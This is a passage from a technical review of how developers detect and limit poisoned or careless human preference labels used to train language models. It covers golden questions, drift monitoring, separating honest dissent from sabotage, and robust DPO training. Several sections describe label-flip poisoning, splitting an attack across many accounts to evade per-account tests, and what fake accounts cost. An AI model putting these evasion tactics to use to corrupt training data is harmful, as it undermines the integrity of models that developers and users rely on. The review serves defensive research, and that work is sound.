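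| A known answer that every careful reader gets right | 100% | 90% | 29 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues found that on three public preference datasets, where most preferences are close, even an ideal test that knew the true preference probabilities would need 100 to 500 expert checks per annotator. On a fourth dataset with clearer preferences, far fewer would be enough. The researchers consider several hundred checks impractical for an annotator who produces perhaps 1,000 labels a week, since the experts might as well do the labelling themselves.

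They recommend showing some pairs twice and checking whether the annotator repeats the choice. This works well if careful people are consistent, but the ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. The check also can't catch someone who reverses every judgment, because the reversed choices can still be consistent.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that golden questions should look like the ordinary pairs and have answers that are certain. It suggests using a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred. A reward model selects the pairs it is most certain about, and experts can then check them. On most of the six datasets tested, the model matched the recorded label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. Some answers may still be wrong,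 so a developer shouldn't demand a perfect score. If careful annotators miss one golden question in 20, only 21% of them will answer every question correctly in a set of 30.

The researchers tested the idea on 90 annotators from Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies. Each annotator judged nine pairs, including two golden questions that decided whether they got a bonus. Half of the annotators saw golden questions that looked like ordinary pairs, while the other half saw the same questions with an instruction to select a particular response.

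| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both golden questions right | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The gap is 11.1 points for the ordinary-looking questions and 7.0 for the others. This fits the claim that ordinary-looking questions work better, but the evidence is weak, because the standard error of the 4.1-point difference would be about 5 points even if equal numbers had passed and failed in each group. People who failed an ordinary-looking question still got four-fifths of the other pairs right, so one failure is a poor reason to discard someone's work.

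Golden questions work less well when annotators adjust to them. If a test is reliable and everyone who scores above a pass mark gets a bonus, an annotator can reduce their effort until they only just pass. In the model that Liu, Cai and colleagues use, the company's loss from not seeing the annotator's effort then shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts this loss by a factor of about 2.4. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that paying in proportion to the number of correct answers makes the loss shrink faster, in proportion to 1/*n*.

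The correct answers to the check questions also need to vary. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), where people rated how harmful images were, all five attention checks showed harmless images. Someone who always selected "Not harmful" would pass them all, so the researchers separately flagged anyone who chose that answer more than 35 times. An attacker with a narrow target can likewise pass by answering general questions honestly, so the set has to include questions on likely targets, such as comparisons where the developer's own model gave the clearly better answer.

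### Choosing a response

The evidence that a developer needs depends on how much damage the response would do if the annotator turned out to be honest.

| Response | Evidence it needs | Cost if the annotator was honest |
|---|---|---|
| Review the record and contact the annotator | One unusual signal | Staff time |
| Collect new labels for the doubtful pairs | Doubt about the pairs, not the person | The price of the labels |
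| Give the labels less weight | A reliability estimate from enough pairs | Some lost information |
| Exclude the annotator's labels | Two largely independent findings, or the same finding on new data | Lost data, and perhaps lost pay |
| Reverse the labels | Agreement far below 50% on clear pairs, confirmed by golden questions | Correct labels become errors |

In the base-rate example, an annotator who fails one test has a 31% chance of being an adversary. That is high enough to justify a review or new labels, but too low to justify exclusion. Failing two independent tests raises the chance to 98%, which is a much better basis for exclusion.

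*Whose View of Safety?* flagged raters for review if they met any of five criteria, including mistakes on attention checks, a total time under 20 minutes and fewer than two comments. The researchers then read each flagged rater's answers. Thoughtful comments could lead them to keep a rater's data, while nonsensical reasons, or many answers in under 10 to 15 seconds mixed with occasional long pauses, counted against keeping it.

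*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset for which annotators gave their personal opinions, so low agreement would have been weak evidence of bad work. The researchers relied on attention tests and written reasons, which they required for 28% of choices in the main phase. They mostly gave annotators more guidance, but removed over 350 who failed several checks. Their examples of "active adversarial behavior" were copied reasons and suspected use of AI tools, which suggest cheating rather than an attempt to corrupt a model.

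An investigator will probably learn more by asking how an annotator understood the instructions than by asking them to confirm individual labels. When Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences in *Aligning to Illusions*, 91% of the swaps went unnoticed, so an honest annotator might defend a choice they never made.

**New labels.** When two responses have similar scores, you can't reliably tell from a single label whether it is honest or flipped. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves that if a label is equally likely to be honest or flipped, even someone who knew the true scores would misclassify it as often as honest annotators choose the lower-scoring response. That is 27% of the time for a score difference of 1 and 5% for a difference of 3.

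More annotators can supply the missing evidence. If they are honest and independent, a majority of three will choose the better response 99% of the time when the difference is 3, and a majority of nine will do so 93% of the time when it is 1.

Luo and colleagues give each label a weight during training. The weight works like *η* in Crowd-BT, but describes one label instead of one annotator. Their method keeps full weight on labels that match the model's predictions and reduces the weight of labels that those predictions strongly contradict.

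The researchers trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons, after flipping 10% to 30% of the labels at random. An automatic judge preferred its answers to those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels 54.1% of the time on average, compared with 40.7% for ordinary DPO on the flipped labels. But the method found only 30% to 31% of the flips, and at best half of the labels it flagged had been flipped. Reversing the flagged labels would have corrupted at least as many as it corrected, so the researchers chose settings that reduced their weights instead. Random flips are also an easier case than an attack concentrated on one topic, where the model may treat the honest labels as the wrong ones.

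When several people judge each pair, a developer can also base the weight on their agreement. Huang and colleagues use

$$\text{weight} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{1-H}{\lambda} + 1\right)$$

where *H* measures disagreement, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split, and *λ* sets how sharply the weight rises with agreement. An even split still has a weight of 0.5, and a unanimous vote can never exceed 1. The most disputed pair therefore keeps at least half the influence of a unanimous one.

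When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They recommend excluding or down-weighting answers with no real preference behind them, but correcting the question or interface if that caused the problem.

A developer can also exclude only some of an annotator's work. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) gives an example in which each batch of 40 questions contained an attention check, two repeated questions and two questions with known answers. The researchers dropped batches with at least two failures, which removed 12% of the data. This approach suits annotators who are careless only some of the time. But if careful annotators pass each check 90% of the time, the rule also drops 8% of their batches.

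*Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) combined two checks for excluding annotators. At least a fifth of each annotator's judgments were on test questions, and the researchers could remove anyone who failed more than a set share, such as 20%. They also calculated kappa for each pair of annotators who shared at least 50 judgments, and averaged these scores only for annotators with at least five such partners. Some annotators never met that requirement, and a developer should treat them as untested rather than as having passed.

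Reversing an annotator's labels is riskier than dropping them, so it needs the strongest evidence. A low score on one topic would justify reversing labels only on that topic.

### Monitoring over time

An annotator can pass every check in the first month and then sell the account, lose interest or begin an attack. A sudden change is informative because most people work consistently. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) followed crowd workers who had completed over 100 tasks and found that their accuracy changed very little over time.

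But repeated testing produces more false alarms. If a developer tests every annotator weekly and each test wrongly flags 1% of honest people, an honest person has a 41% chance of being flagged within a year, assuming the weeks are independent. That would be about 2,000 of 4,975 honest annotators. Dividing the 1% by 52 keeps each person's yearly risk below 1%, but only if the developer fixes the number of tests in advance.

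An anytime-valid test allows the developer to check after every answer and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. One way to build such a test is to keep a running product over the golden questions:

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{accuracy has fallen})}{P(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{accuracy is unchanged})}$$

The product starts at 1. If the annotator hasn't changed, the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, no matter how often the developer checks it.

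Suppose the annotator used to get 95% of golden questions right, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 75%. Each right answer multiplies the product by 0.75/0.95, or 0.79, and each wrong one by 0.25/0.05, or 5. After a fall to 75%, the product typically reaches 100 in about 20 questions. With 5,000 annotators, a limit of 100 could flag up to 50 honest people. Raising the limit to 5,000 reduces this to about one, but detection then takes about 38 questions.

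A long honest record makes the product very small, which delays detection of a later change. After 100 golden questions at 95% accuracy, the product would typically take more than 80 further questions to reach 100. The developer can avoid this delay by starting a new product each month and dividing the permitted error rate among the products.

*Who Drifted* (2026) used known-answer items to detect changes in the judge that scores language models, and compared an anytime-valid test with an ordinary rolling test. The rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. The anytime-valid test raised false alarms on 3%, and still caught 83% to 100% of the real changes.

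An alarm shows when an annotator's answers changed, but not why. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that working conditions may be responsible, so the investigator should check for longer shifts or a new quota. If answers from many accounts change on the same day, new instructions or an interface change may be a better explanation than an attack.

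## How can an honest dissenter be told apart from an attacker?

Agreement tests measure how far an annotator is from the majority, and an honest person with a minority view can be as far from it as an attacker. Suppose most annotators want chatbots to give medical advice directly and choose the more direct answer in 75% of pairs. A few dissenters sincerely prefer answers that send the user to a doctor, and choose the direct answer in only 25%. A saboteur who shares the majority's taste but reverses every judgment on the topic also chooses it in 25%. Agreement, infit and target bias would be the same for the dissenters and the saboteur, and labelling speed would not separate them either, because both would take time to read.

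Honest dissenters probably outnumber adversaries. In the earlier example of 5,000 annotators with 25 adversaries, if 5% of the honest annotators held the opposite view on the target topic, there would be about ten dissenters for every adversary.

### What filtering does to minority opinions

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, studied whether common filters remove spammers or people who disagree. They needed data in which several people had answered each question and someone had already identified the spammers. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable.

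| | DICES-350 | Survey of Mechanical Turk workers |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge harmful language on a 3-point scale | Give opinions about crowd work on a 7-point scale |
| Questions | 350 | 16 |
| Annotators | 123 | 207 |
| Known spammers | 19 | 40 |

The researchers ranked annotators by MACE, by average kappa with the others, and by CrowdTruth, which scores agreement but partly allows for ambiguous questions. As a baseline, they also ranked annotators at random. They then removed the lowest-ranked annotators a few at a time and compared the remaining labels with those of the known non-spammers.

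On the survey, no method classified annotators more accurately than removing nobody. Removing someone improves accuracy only if that person is a spammer, so at every cut-off at least half of the people removed were honest. On DICES-350, kappa and MACE did better than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and they worked best at about 2% to 4%. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody.

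The filters also generally reduced the variety of answers, and all of them moved the average answers away from those of the non-spammers once they removed more than about 5% of annotators. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend removing fewer than 5%. That limit is about six people in DICES-350 and ten in the survey, so most of the spammers would remain.

Most spammers' answers were about as varied as everyone else's. The ones who stood out, mainly in DICES-350, were less random than honest people. The researchers measured this by entropy:

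$$H = -\sum p \log_2 p$$

Here *p* is the share of an annotator's answers in each category. On a 3-point scale, entropy is 1.58 for someone who uses each answer equally often and 0 for someone who always gives the same answer. The identifiable spammers had entropies close to 0.

Spammers who always give the most common answer can have a higher agreement rate than honest annotators. Suppose honest annotators answer "safe" 60% of the time, "unsure" 25% and "unsafe" 15%, and their disagreements are independent. Two of them will match 44.5% of the time, but a spammer who always answers "safe" will match each of them 60% of the time. When Fleisig and colleagues added artificial spammers who answered at random, kappa, CrowdTruth and MACE all detected them well. Kappa and CrowdTruth failed on artificial spammers who always gave the most common answer. MACE caught all of these on DICES-350 but failed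 on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer and MACE treated it as correct.

These were ratings and survey answers, not pairwise choices. Always clicking left on shuffled pairs doesn't raise agreement, but a habit of choosing the longer response could. Honest people may also look less unusual when they judge pairs. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, found that annotators agreed more on pairwise choices than on ratings. Each annotator's average rating fell between 2.30 and 3.65, perhaps partly because they used the scale differently. Choosing between two items removes that difference, so the 5% limit may not apply to preference labels.

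It also isn't a limit for removing attackers, because neither dataset was known to contain any. Even the spammer labels came from earlier quality checks, which may sometimes have been wrong.

Repeating the study on preference pairs would be hard with public data. *Whose Gold?* (2026) set out to compare groups of annotators in four preference datasets but could use only two. One of the other two had no items judged by more than one person, and the other had no annotator identities.

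### Are some dissenting answers not opinions at all?

Ghafouri and colleagues worry about a different mistake, which is treating an answer as a minority opinion when the annotator has no opinion. They distinguish genuine preferences from answers with no preference behind them, preferences constructed on the spot, and errors caused by the task or by inattention.

Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, in which someone had rated the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that 25 had no real preference behind them, 14 were constructed preferences, four were errors and one was a genuine but unsettled view. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The classifications depend on the researchers' reading of each case, and the proportions don't describe PRISM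 as a whole because all 44 cases were chosen for their inconsistency.

They also used a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts. When two prompts made the same request in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave a score of 100 to one version of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

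The finding that filtering changes 18.6% of majority verdicts comes from the same data, but not from repeated questions. For each annotator, the researchers divided the variation in ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. They then simulated panels of five annotators. Panels drawn from the more consistent half reached a different majority verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11 prompts. The 18.6% figure seems to add the two together, so the filter itself changes closer to 11% of verdicts.

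The 13.2-point shift in average ratings needs a similar correction, because it is the gap between the two halves. The more consistent half gave higher harm ratings, so keeping only that half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

This measure of inconsistency could also penalise careful annotators. Someone might reasonably give 5 to a question about preventing self-injury and 95 to a request for methods, though both belong to the same theme. An annotator who condemned only the worst prompts in each theme would look inconsistent as well as permissive, which might explain part of the gap.

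### Where the two positions conflict

Neither team treats disagreement as simply error, but they differ in what they assume about an unusual label. Fleisig and colleagues would keep it unless there were good evidence that it came from a spammer. Ghafouri and colleagues want evidence that a preference exists before a developer treats the label as one. The filter in their simulation excluded half of the annotators, ten times the limit that Fleisig and colleagues recommend.

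The evidence for the first position is stronger in one important respect, because Fleisig and colleagues had a list of known spammers and could show that heavy filtering moved the labels away from honest opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues had no such list. They found that filtering changed the verdicts, which shows that the choice of annotators matters but not that the filtered verdicts are better. They say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

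Fleisig and colleagues warn against removing people for disagreeing with others, while the repeat tests in PRISM compare people with themselves. These positions are compatible when an annotator's answers are either very stable or very unstable. An annotator who disagrees with the majority and gives the same answer a month later passes the repeat test and is the kind of person Fleisig and colleagues want to protect. Removing someone who rates the same greeting 10 and then 100 does not discard a minority opinion. Cases in between are harder, such as someone who chooses response A three times out of four. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this can be a weak preference worth training on.

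### What pairwise choices alone can't reveal

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that if each annotator judges only one pair, a developer can fail to find hidden groups of annotators from their choices, however many people take part.

Suppose half of the annotators have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half. If one group sees a score difference of *d* between two responses, the other sees −*d*. Writing σ for the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model, the share choosing the first response is

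$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(-d) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The labels for every pair split evenly, as they would if everyone tossed a coin, or if the second group were saboteurs who shared the first group's preferences and reported the opposite.

Asking people to choose the best of three responses can reveal the two groups. Suppose the responses are cautious, balanced and direct. Half the annotators score them −2, 0 and 2, and the other half score them 2, 0 and −2. If the chance of choosing a response is proportional to *e* raised to its score, 44% of all annotators will choose the cautious response, 12% the balanced one and 44% the direct one. Annotators choosing at random would pick each a third of the time. This difference shows that there are two groups, but not whether either is dishonest.

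The general proof for three responses assumes that each person's score is a weighted sum of known features, that the responses vary enough, and that developers assign responses without regard to annotators' preferences. In a simulation with two opposite personality types and a third type, models trained on three-way choices were 58.4% accurate on each of the opposite types, while models trained on pairs were 51.5% and 55.0% accurate.

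The impossibility result covers only choices that nobody can link to a person, and its proof uses two equal and exactly opposite groups. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) uses a looser definition of identifiability that allows rare exceptions of this kind. Chidambaram and colleagues also show that enough varied pairs from one person reveal that person's preferences, which is another reason to keep account identifiers. The number of pairs needed grows with the number of features in the reward model.

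Repeated pairs help too. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

*D*<sub>different</sub> is how often two people disagree about a pair, and *D*<sub>same</sub> is how often one person disagrees with their own earlier choice. *τ* measures stable disagreement between people. It is 0 when there is no stable disagreement and 1 when people form two equal camps and never change their minds. The table shows three explanations for a 50–50 split on a pair.

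| Explanation | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | *τ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Two equal camps, each choosing its own side 80% of the time | 50% | 32% | 0.36 |
| Two equal camps that never waver | 50% | 0% | 1 |

An "unsure" option would also show how many people have no preference, which a forced choice hides. The researchers tested their formulas only on synthetic data, and the repeat formula assumes that people don't remember their first answer. They also point out that stable disagreement doesn't necessarily reflect different values. It could come from different interpretations of the task or from a group of saboteurs.

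### Tests of sincerity

Five kinds of evidence might help distinguish dissent from an attack. Researchers have tested parts of most of them, but none of the studies below included known attackers.

| Evidence | What researchers have tested | What is only plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice on repeated pairs | Whether answers are stable | That attackers' answers are less stable |
| Stable view across topics | Whether ratings are consistent within a theme | That attackers lack a coherent view |
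| Written reasons | Whether reasons separate mistakes from honest variation | That attackers give worse reasons |
| Match with a known group | Whether personal traits predict ratings | That attackers fit no group |
| Sudden onset | Whether a test can detect a change in accuracy | That a sudden change indicates an attack |

**Repeated pairs.** People often agree with themselves more than with others. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators rerated some images after five months. Their old and new ratings correlated at 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different annotators in the main study. But *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) found the opposite when two annotators rescored 250 texts. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more than either annotator's new scores did with their own old ones.

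Repeated items can provide evidence that a dissenter isn't careless, but they can't identify someone who reverses every judgment. A dissenter who chooses the minority side 80% of the time will repeat a choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and so will a saboteur who reverses an equally firm preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but even 20 may not be enough to identify a careless one. Over 20 repeats, the dissenter should give the same answer about 14 times and a random clicker 10 times, a gap of only 1.6 standard deviations.

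An honest dissenter's preferences should be consistent across topics. Someone who values caution, for example, should prefer cautious answers about medicine, money and law, whichever model wrote them. An attacker promoting one model should prefer its answers even when they are less cautious. If an annotator keeps choosing a usually cautious model, the investigator can send them pairs in which the other model's answer is more cautious. Choosing the other model's answers would be evidence that the annotator sincerely values caution.

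Nobody appears to have tried this on attackers, and it would fail if the attacker wanted to promote a view that some annotators honestly hold. A committed supporter of a political party and a paid propagandist for it might make the same choices on every topic. Their labels wouldn't show that the supporter was honestly reporting which answer seemed better while the propagandist was trying to change the model.

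*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of written reasons. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed all 1,933 reasons without being told who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepted any of the reasons given for it.

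When annotators reviewed their own reasons for their labels, they rejected or were unsure about 11% of them. Dropping these raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the 500 items still had an average of 1.5 different labels each. The review removed mistakes while keeping much of the honest disagreement. It also didn't rely on the majority, and in one case an annotator rejected their own reason even though two of the other three annotators accepted it.

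The work took each annotator about 41 hours, or five minutes per item, so it would be practical only for disputed labels. An attacker could also write a plausible reason and stand by it later. *EVADE* (2025) studies whether language models can write and check such explanations. That might save annotators time, but a dishonest annotator can use the same models to write convincing reasons.

Sincere dissent is more plausible if people with a particular background or set of values often share the annotator's view. But personal traits predict individual ratings poorly. Li and colleagues recorded annotators' age, education, politics, moral values and other traits. These explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%. The researchers note that their design limits how much traits can explain, because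 most of the variation is between prompts. Even so, many sincere dissenters won't resemble any known group, and an investigator shouldn't count that against them. Resembling a known group is also weak evidence of honesty when people can buy accounts in someone else's name.

The monitoring tests described earlier can show when an annotator's accuracy suddenly changed, but no study here tests whether they can distinguish an attack from a change of mind. Honest people can also change together. The two Estonian annotators' scores were only weakly correlated in the first round, so their later agreement could have looked like the start of coordination. A steady record doesn't rule out an attack either, because someone who reverses labels from the first day has no earlier behaviour to compare against.

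## What do these signals miss, and what protects training then?

Every test of an annotator needs enough judgments to tell whether a bad record is due to chance. When several accounts split an attack between them, each account may have made too few.

### Fifty labels across ten accounts

An annotator who reverses all 50 of their judgments on a target topic is easy to catch once an investigator looks at that topic. Suppose instead that ten accounts each reverse five. An honest annotator who matches the majority 75% of the time will match it on one or none of five pairs with probability

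$$0.25^5 + 5 \times 0.75 \times 0.25^4 = \frac{1}{64}$$

If 5,000 annotators each judge five pairs on the topic, about 78 honest people and six of the ten attacking accounts will have a record that bad. If an investigator flagged everyone with such a record, about one in 13 would be an attacker. Flagging only people who matched on none of the five pairs would catch about two attackers and five honest people.

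Public leaderboards often have even less data on each voter. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* based its simulations on 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users, an average of 3.5 votes each, and about a third of those votes were ties. Attackers who imitate normal behaviour are even harder to detect.

### Pooling accounts and topics

Pooling the ten accounts recovers the lost evidence. They match the majority on about 12.5 of 50 pairs, while honest annotators would match on 37.5. The gap is 8.2 standard deviations, the same as for a single attacker.

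But the reason for grouping the accounts has to come from outside the labels, such as a shared device. Pooling the ten accounts with the lowest agreement doesn't show that they are adversarial, because the ten lowest among 5,000 honest annotators would typically have only about five matches in 50 pairs between them.

An investigator can also pool the labels from everyone who worked on a topic. Suppose the 5,000 annotators divide into 125 groups of 40, and each group judges a different topic. On the attacked topic, 30 honest people and ten attackers produce 200 labels. About 125 of these should match the majority, which is 4.1 standard deviations below the usual 150, provided the attackers haven't changed the majority. If every annotator were honest, the chance of any of the 125 topics falling this low would be less than 1%.

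The same 50 labels would be hard to detect in a topic that all 5,000 people judged. They would lower the number of matches by about 25 out of 18,750, or 0.4 standard deviations. But they would also make up only 0.2% of the topic's labels, so they would probably change little of what the model learned about it. Checking whole topics therefore works best for topics with few labels, where an attack could do the most damage.

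Low agreement on a topic may only mean that honest people disagree about it. The spread of annotators' scores gives another clue. If everyone matched the majority 62.5% of the time on the topic, their scores out of five would vary only by chance. If 30 people matched it 75% of the time and ten matched it 25% of the time, the average would be the same, but the variance would be about 1.8 times as large. Two honest camps could produce the same spread, so it doesn't prove an attack. The developer can buy new labels without proof, and at 38 seconds each, 200 new judgments take about two hours.

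### What an attack costs

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* concedes that no defence can completely stop an attacker with enough money. It therefore also asks how much defences add to the price:

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{preparation}}$$

*N* is the number of actions the attack needs, and *m* is the number one account can take. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. Preparation is the one-off cost of learning to recognise the target model's answers.

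Without defences, an attacker needs only one account and each action costs almost nothing, so preparation is nearly the whole cost. The paper estimates this cost at no more than $440. That isn't the actual cost of attacking Chatbot Arena, which already had bot detection and prompt filters.

Identity checks raise the price of an account, and rate limits force the attacker to use more accounts. Rate limits matter because an attack takes many more actions than votes. In the paper's simulations, moving a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes but 206,000 actions, because the target model appeared in only a small share of battles.

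The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives an idea of how much a phone check adds to the cost of a fake account. In the year to July 2025, verifying a fake account by text message cost an average of $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM costs and photo ID rules push prices up. The table applies those prices to the 206,000 actions and leaves out every other cost.

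| Actions allowed per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $0.26 each | Cost at $4.93 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 206 | $54 | $1,016 |
| 100 | 2,060 | $536 | $10,156 |
| 10 | 20,600 | $5,356 | $101,558 |

The true cost would be higher because some purchased verifications fail. The Cambridge researchers' attempts to verify US Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another.

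A phone check alone is therefore a weak barrier unless the rate limit is tight. But a tight limit also restricts honest users and leaves less evidence about each account. With 100 actions per account, an attacking account would cast only one or two votes involving the target, too few for any test of a single account to be of much use.

Raising the cost of each action avoids this problem. Requiring a CAPTCHA that costs one cent to solve for every action would add $2,060 to the cost of the attack. The paper estimates that rejecting repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per action, or roughly $450,000 in this example. Rejecting repeated prompts could fail if a model's answers are easy to recognise on any prompt.

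Estimates of account costs can also be too high, because one phone number can verify several accounts. Suppose a number costs $2 and verifies up to five accounts, and each account has other costs of $0.50. Ten accounts cost $25 if each has its own number, but only $9 if they share two. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) used published phone-verification prices and found that assuming a separate number for each account overstated the cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. Market prices like those in the table may already include some of this saving. A low enough cap on accounts per number removes the saving without adding any cost for an honest person with one account.

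The cost formula describes unpaid voters. A paid annotator earns money for each judgment, so the cost per action can be negative. On a paid platform, most of the deterrence therefore has to come from the price of getting and keeping an account.

### Training without the most influential pairs

A developer can also assume that some flips will go unnoticed and train in a way that limits their effect. Two methods from October 2026 do this without using annotator identities.

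*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* assumes that an attacker flipped at most *K* of the *N* labels. It doesn't try to find them. Instead, it removes the *K* comparisons whose reversal would move training furthest. The paper studies a simple model that scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features *ψ*, for which the effect of a flip is

$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert \psi(x_i, y_1) - \psi(x_i, y_2) \rVert$$

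where *β* is the constant in DPO's score. Responses with very different features get a high *s*. Flipping the label doesn't change *s*, so an attacker can't use flips to hide a pair from the filter. The developer then minimises the ordinary DPO penalty over the remaining *N* − *K* comparisons. A softer version keeps every comparison but gives less weight to those with the highest *s*.

If there are at most *K* flips and training stays within a bounded region, the paper guarantees that the gradient differs from the one that ordinary DPO would follow on clean data by at most

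$$B + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

*B* is the error from discarding honest labels, and *δ* is the highest *s* among the comparisons that remain. The limit holds wherever the attacker places the flips, and it leads to a limit on how far the trained model can move.

This guarantee doesn't prove that trimming helps. Under ordinary DPO, *K* flips can shift the gradient by at most *S*/*N*, where *S* is the sum of the *K* highest values of *s*. When the paper replaces *B* with an explicit upper limit, the guaranteed limit becomes *S*/*N* plus further terms, which is larger than without trimming. Whether trimming reduces the damage depends on where the flips are and how much the discarded honest labels mattered.

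The researchers trained the simple model on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset after flipping 30% of the labels. The table gives the average distance (KL divergence) from a model trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels. A distance of zero means that the two models give the same probabilities.

| Training method | Random flips | Flips on the pairs with the highest *s* | Flips aimed at a chosen model |
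|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Pull towards the starting model | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and pull | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for a known rate of random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trimming almost eliminated the damage when the flips were on the pairs it removed. When the attacker chose flips to push training towards a particular model, trimming removed only 42% of them and did worse than no defence. A penalty for moving away from the starting model was much more useful against this attack, and adding trimming helped a little more. The correction for random flips was the best method when its assumption held, but by far the worst when the attacker aimed the flips.

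The paper calls 30% a severe stress test. In smaller experiments on three datasets with only 5% of labels flipped, the penalty changed the model more than the attack did, leaving it further from the clean model than ordinary DPO did. On Stanford Human Preferences, the distance was 0.030 with the penalty and 0.015 with ordinary DPO.

An average distance can also hide a narrow attack. If one prompt in 200 concerns the target, a distance of 2 on those prompts adds only 0.01 to the average.

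### Training with a weight for each comparison

The method by Luo and colleagues, which gives each comparison a reliability weight *w* between 0 and 1, doesn't require an estimate of how many labels are wrong. If the model gives the recorded label a probability *p*, the method calculates the chance of seeing that label as

$$r = wp + (1-w)(1-p)$$

A weight of 1 trusts the label, 0.5 ignores it and 0 reverses it. Training looks for the model and the weights that together minimise

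$$-\sum_i \ln r_i + \sum_i P(w_i)$$

*P* is a penalty for reducing trust in a label. Without it, the method would reverse every label that was unlikely under the model. For a label with *p* = 0.05, lowering *w* from 1 to 0 reduces the first term from 3.0 to 0.05. The penalty is zero at *w* = 1, rises as *w* falls, and then levels off, so only labels that are very unlikely under the model lose weight.

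Training starts with ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating the weights and the model. As in Crowd-BT, a completely reversed solution would fit equally well, so the method needs a starting model whose preferences are roughly correct. Ordinary DPO usually provides one when labels are flipped at random, but it may not when the flips depend on the content of the responses.

Luo and colleagues prove that, given a good starting point, the method's estimates approach the true preferences as the data grows, even if a fixed share of labels is wrong. The proof covers a model that scores responses by a weighted sum of features. It also requires score differences to grow faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so that preferences become clearer as the dataset grows.

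This condition is hard to meet. Identifying every flipped label from one label per pair requires score differences within pairs at least about as large as the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons. That logarithm is 9.9 for the 19,852 comparisons in the researchers' language-model experiment. At a difference of 9.9, only about one honest annotator in 20,000 would choose the lower-scoring response. The proof also doesn't cover the settings the researchers used for the language model.

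In simulations where all the flipped labels were on clear pairs, with score differences of at least 3.5, the method found 95% of the flips and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the honest labels. In simulations that included closer pairs, it reduced the error in the estimated preferences, compared with ordinary DPO, by 40% when flips were random and by 21% when they depended on a feature of the responses, which is closer to a targeted attack.

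In the language-model experiment, the method's lead over ordinary DPO trained without added flips is harder to interpret. The method won 55.1% of the time when 30% of its labels were flipped, but also 52.8% of the time with no added flips. Much of its lead must therefore come from something other than handling the added flips, perhaps from correcting errors in the original labels.

### What each approach assumes about bad labels

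Detection and robust training depend on different things.

| Approach | Assumption about bad labels | Needs annotator identities? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing annotators | Honest annotators outnumber those answering backwards, and each suspect has judged enough pairs | Yes |
| Golden questions | No limit on the share, but the questions must cover the target | Yes |
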